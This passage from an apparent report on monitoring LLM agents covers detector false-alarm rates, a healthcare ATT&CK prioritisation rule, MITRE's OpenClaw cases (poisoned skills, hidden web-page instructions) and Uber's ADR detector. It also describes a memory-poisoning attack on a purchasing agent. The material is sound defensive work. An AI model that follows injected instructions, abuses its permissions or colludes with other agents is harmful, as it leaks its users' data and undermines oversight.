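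AlignmentCheck performed much better on unfamiliar data, with an AUROC of 0.930. This released monitor asks a language model whether the agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set. With an openly available model, however, it would still raise more than nine false alerts for every true one at a 2% attack rate. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites a worse result, from a detector that wrongly flagged 66.7% of benign data.

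#### Ways to reduce the burden

The most effective remedy is to check only the calls that can cause harm. Suppose 5,000 of the million calls send something to a new outside address, and eight of the ten malicious calls are among them. With the same error rates, a detector that examines only those 5,000 calls would raise 7.6 true alerts and about five false ones. The company would miss the other two malicious calls, but the list of alerts would be short enough for someone to read. The false alarm rate would probably be higher in this group, because harmless emails to new addresses look more like attacks than harmless calendar look-ups do. But even at ten times the rate, the analyst would have about 50 false alerts instead of 1,000.

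A company can also have software sort the alerts. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested five ways of using language models for this on 1,247 alerts from a four-day staged attack. All five missed at least 40.4% of the alerts that belonged to the attack. Their own system, AIDA, missed 3.1% and passed 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. The test replayed one attack on a company network, so the results may differ for attacks on agents or when far fewer of the alerts are real.

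*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* considers waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all. In the purchasing attack, the company can keep a suspicious note in quarantine until more evidence arrives, but it has to decide about a suspicious email before the mail server delivers it.

### An explicit rule from healthcare

Most organisations don't have the figures for a calculation like the one for attacks A and B, but they can use a written rule based on public data instead. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (Rahi, Siddika and colleagues, 2026) offers one for hospitals. It identifies 44 threats known to target healthcare (25 attacker groups, 14 malware families and five campaigns) and collects the 333 ATT&CK techniques that these threats use.

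The rule combines how many of the 44 use a technique with how many data sources ATT&CK lists for it. A data source is a kind of record in which the technique could appear. The rule has three tiers:

- Tier 1, for immediate detection, contains techniques that at least ten of the 44 use. It also contains those that at least six use and for which ATT&CK lists two data sources or fewer. A third way in is a link to a software flaw that attackers have exploited in ransomware campaigns.
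- Tier 2 contains the other techniques that three to nine of the 44 use.
- Tier 3 contains the rest.

This puts 42 techniques in Tier 1, 103 in Tier 2 and, by subtraction, 188 in Tier 3. PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, is in Tier 1 because 19 of the 44 use it. File Deletion is also in Tier 1, although only nine use it, because it has two data sources.

The published list doesn't fully follow the rule. Web Shell, Scheduled Task and LSASS Memory appear in Tier 1 but belong in Tier 2 under the stated criteria, since each has eight or nine users, six or seven data sources, and no link to an exploited flaw. Some counts also differ between the text and the table. Windows Command Shell, for example, has 11 users in one and 17 in the other. A hospital should apply the rule to the data instead of copying the list.

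A more basic problem is that the prioritization rule ranks a technique higher when it has few data sources, while the formula for an alert's value gives alerts for that technique a lower value, because a detection rule can't catch much without records. Both can be right if the company sets priorities separately for collecting telemetry and writing detection rules. If a common technique has few records, that is a good reason to collect better telemetry. Until that telemetry exists, staff will get more from writing detection rules for techniques they can already see.

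Rahi and colleagues describe detection for 12 of the Tier 1 techniques as deployable at zero cost, because rules for them already exist in Sigma, a public format for detection rules. Analysts still need time to review the alerts, however. The 12 include PowerShell and Windows Command Shell, which administrators use every day, so the rules can flag legitimate work.

#### How far the rule carries over to agents

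The second condition already needs rewriting for conventional systems, because the study used version 15.1 of ATT&CK and MITRE has since deprecated data sources. The October 2025 release that deprecated them also introduced analytics, and the October 2026 release has 1,770 analytics for enterprise systems. A team could instead count how many of a technique's analytics it has the telemetry to run.

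For agents, the first condition is the larger obstacle. No comparable record exists of dozens of criminal groups and the agent techniques each one uses. Under the healthcare thresholds, memory poisoning would probably land in Tier 3 today for lack of data. Rahi and colleagues had the same problem with reconnaissance, the stage at which attackers gather information about a target. No reconnaissance technique reached Tier 1 or 2, and they warn readers to treat this as a gap in the records, not a reason to stop monitoring.

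They do extend their results to clinical AI, partly through 33 links that MITRE publishes between ATT&CK and ATLAS techniques. They argue that hospitals need no separate AI detection programme for the Tier 1 techniques. This argument is convincing for the conventional parts of an attack. If someone steals the purchasing agent's password, for example, the usual rules for stolen accounts apply. Valid accounts are used in 12 of the 44 healthcare threats. But those rules would not have detected the false note, because the agent logged in as itself and used its own permissions.

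The form of the rule is still worth copying because its thresholds are public, so anyone can check whether a technique meets them. A version for AI agents could replace the number of attackers with the technique's evidence grade and the number of attack paths through the company's own system that depend on the technique.

### Choke points

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Top ATT&CK Techniques* provides a method for ranking ATT&CK techniques, because defending against all of them isn't practical. The method considers prevalence, choke points and "actionability", which is the opportunity to detect or mitigate a technique with publicly available controls and analytics. Microsoft, which helped develop the method, describes a choke point as a step where many attack paths converge on one technique or branch out from it.

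There is some evidence that attacks share such steps. *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) found a small core of techniques that appeared in almost all of its scenarios, and others that appeared in only one.

For agents, the main example is the OpenClaw investigation that MITRE (2026) published in February. It covers four cases from a ten-day period.

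| Case | How it begins | What it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed control interfaces | Hundreds of OpenClaw control pages are open to the internet | Access to stored credentials and full control inside the agent's container |
| Poisoned skill | A user installs an extension with a hidden prompt | Code runs on the user's computer |
| One-click attack | A user opens a malicious link | Changed settings, and commands outside the isolated environment |
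| Remote control by injection | The agent reads a web page with hidden instructions | The attacker's instructions persist in later system prompts |

The three techniques that recur in these cases are prompt injection, use of the agent's tools, and changes to its configuration. All three may be choke points, but some are better places for an alert than others.

Tool use is on nearly every attack path because agents act through tools. It is also part of nearly every harmless task, so alerts on tool use in general would mostly be false alarms (the base-rate problem). Prompt injection is hard to recognise in text. Configuration changes look like the best candidate to detect first, because they should be rare in normal operation and are easy to record. MITRE also listed the mitigations for them as still under investigation, and detection is more valuable while prevention is missing.

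MITRE treats a technique's frequency in these four cases, and its evidence grade, as signs of how likely it is in the real world, but all four cases came from security researchers. MITRE's graph of the attack paths is therefore better evidence of how OpenClaw's parts connect than of what criminals will do. The graph is still useful for finding choke points, which depend mainly on those connections. If every path to the stored credentials passes through one settings file, that file is worth monitoring whichever path attackers prefer.

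A company can find its choke points by drawing the paths to a particular harm, then removing one step at a time and checking which paths still lead to it. An attacker who wants the purchasing company's contracts could start with a supplier's file, a malicious tool or a misled employee. If the attacker relies on the agent's existing tools, all these paths end with an outgoing email, so email is a choke point for theft. Email isn't a choke point for sabotage, because an attacker can get the agent to prepare wrong payments without sending anything out.

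### What happened when Uber did this

The Agentic AI Detection and Response system (ADR) applies several of these ideas. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *ADR* that it ran at Uber for more than ten months, reached over 7,200 computers and processed more than 10,000 agent sessions a day.

ADR's software on each employee's computer reads the records that the coding assistants Cursor, Cline and Claude Code keep locally, and reconstructs the user's request, the agent's reasoning, and each tool call with its result. Ordinary security software would show that a program read a password file and then contacted a website. ADR's records would also show that the user had asked only for a summary of a support ticket, so the activity is probably an attack rather than routine work.

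Detection has two stages. In the first, a language model quickly screens every session and passes on any that aren't clearly harmless. In the second, another model investigates these and can look up a tool's source code, known attack patterns and company policies. Before deployment, a separate system generates new variants of attacks and adds useful findings to the list of known patterns.

#### The benchmark

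Li and colleagues sort attacks into 17 techniques under five tactics. Their benchmark, ADR-Bench, has 42 malicious tasks that cover all 17 techniques, along with 260 benign tasks.

| Tactic | Techniques | Example | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access and execution | 6 | Indirect prompt injection | 13 of 19 |
| Permission abuse | 2 | Exploiting excessive tool permissions | 1 of 5 |
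| Security control bypass | 3 | Collusion between malicious agents | 5 of 5 |
| Reasoning and data manipulation | 4 | Long-term goal hijacking | 5 of 9 |
| Operational impact | 2 | Exhausting resources | 4 of 4 |

The numbers per tactic are small, but the weakest result is the most relevant to the purchasing company, whose agent could send email far too freely. Excessive permissions are hard to detect because the agent is allowed to take each action.

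The researchers compared ADR with three other detectors on ADR-Bench and on AgentDojo, the public benchmark for prompt injection.

| Detector | ADR-Bench: attacks caught (of 42) | ADR-Bench: false alarms (of 260) | AgentDojo: attacks caught (of 38) | AgentDojo: false alarms (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 | 0 | 38 | 3 |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 | 32 | 3 |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 | 27 | 8 |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 | 37 | 21 |

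ADR did best on both benchmarks, though its developers also built one of them, ADR-Bench. LlamaFirewall caught almost every attack on one benchmark and very few on the other, so a company shouldn't choose a detector based on a single test.

Zero false alarms in 260 tasks is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1.1%. At 10,000 sessions a day, that rate would produce about 115 false alerts.

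The first stage saves money but misses some attacks. When the researchers removed it and sent everything to the second stage, detection rose from 66.7% to 80.5%. The change also produced two false alarms and raised the cost per task from $0.024 to $0.031. If real sessions cost the same as benchmark tasks, skipping the first stage would add about $70 a day at Uber's volume. That may be worth paying for a company that fears one expensive leak, as long as the extra false alarms stay manageable.

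#### The deployment

Analysts at Uber judged 34% of the alerts they received to be real problems. Another 17% correctly detected activity that was harmless, mostly the work of Uber's own security testers, and 49% were false. Many of the false alerts involved long, complicated sessions, such as an agent analysing a large codebase. This precision is far below the benchmark's perfect score and close to the level at which Axelsson expected people to stop trusting an alarm.

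Most of the real problems were passwords and other credentials that had left the company's network by accident. The deployment is therefore good evidence that ADR finds careless disclosures, but weaker evidence about deliberate attacks. ADR detected both of the multi-stage attacks that Li and colleagues describe, which were an internal exercise and a re-enactment of a published attack.

The software collects records once an hour, so credentials had often left the network by the time an alert appeared. There were also too many credential alerts for staff to review by hand. Uber therefore added a simple check that scans prompts for credentials and can block a prompt before it reaches the agent. Of the check's 212 flags, 206 were correct, a precision of 97.2%, but this figure doesn't measure how many credentials the check missed.

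So the most common detection led to a preventive control. This is often the right outcome when the pattern is fixed and a late alert would prevent little harm. Li and colleagues note that such simple checks miss attacks that can only be recognized in context. The false note about an auditor is an example because it contains nothing that looks like a password.

The published ADR sensor reads the records of coding assistants on employees' computers, so the purchasing company would have to collect equivalent records from its own agent. It would also need to keep them for at least the three weeks between the note and the leak. Uber stores this data for 13 months.

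### An order for the purchasing agent

The right order for the purchasing company depends on what it can already record and prevent. At low maturity, we assume it has a mail log, a payment log and one IT employee with an hour a day for alerts. At high maturity, it records the source of every note, can connect events from different sessions, requires human approval for emails to new addresses, and has analysts who can pause the agent at any time. The ranks below are judgements based on the formula, not measurements.

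| What to detect | Telemetry needed | Rank at low maturity | Rank at high maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent emails an address outside the supplier database | Mail log with recipients; supplier database | 1 | 5 |
| A tool, its description or the agent's permissions change | Daily copies of the tool list and settings | 2 | 4 |
| The agent prepares a payment to a recently changed bank account | Payment log; history of supplier records | 3 | 6 |
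| A note based on an outside file names an address, an account or someone's access rights | Memory writes, with text and source | Record only | 1 |
| The agent uses such a note and then sends data out | Memory reads, tool calls and emails, connected by task | Not yet possible | 2 |
| A supplier receives another supplier's contract | Email attachments matched with contract records | Not yet possible | 3 |

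A company at low maturity should monitor email first because stolen data has to pass through it, the log already exists, and the agent probably writes to only a few new addresses a day. The mail server should hold messages to new addresses until the employee has looked at them, since an alert after delivery would prevent almost no theft. If the server can't hold them, the company should stop the agent from emailing new addresses and use the employee's hour for something else.

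Changes to tools and permissions come second. They can enable many different attacks, and they are rare, so a rule that flags them adds little work. Payments come third because the finance employee already checks them, but a warning about a changed bank account takes little effort to add and gives that employee a reason to phone the supplier.

The company shouldn't yet raise alerts about memory. Without the source of each note, a rule can't distinguish a supplier's claim from an employee's instruction, and it would flag dozens of harmless notes. But the company should start storing each note's text and source now, because it will need both to build a better rule later.

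At high maturity, a person must approve emails to new addresses, so the email rule drops to fifth place. It now detects any such email sent without approval, which should almost never happen. The memory rule moves to the top because it can expose the attack weeks before any harm occurs. It will raise some false alarms, since suppliers sometimes change their addresses and bank accounts, but nobody has to resolve them within seconds.

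The second rule helps the person who approves emails, because a request to send contracts to an auditor looks much less convincing next to a warning that the auditor's address came from a supplier's delivery schedule. The third rule covers an attacker who has taken over a known supplier's mailbox, a case that approval for new addresses doesn't cover.

Tool changes rank fourth, assuming the company reviews every update before installing it. If the company connects the agent to the freight firm's outside server, it can no longer do that review, and the rule for detecting tool changes should move back towards the top.

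The company can replace some of these judgements with figures by staging attacks. If testers plant ten false notes and the memory rule flags seven before the agent uses them, the best estimate of d is 70%, assuming nothing caught such notes before. With only ten trials, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The test would still show whether the rule works at all, which the company can't learn by waiting for real attackers.
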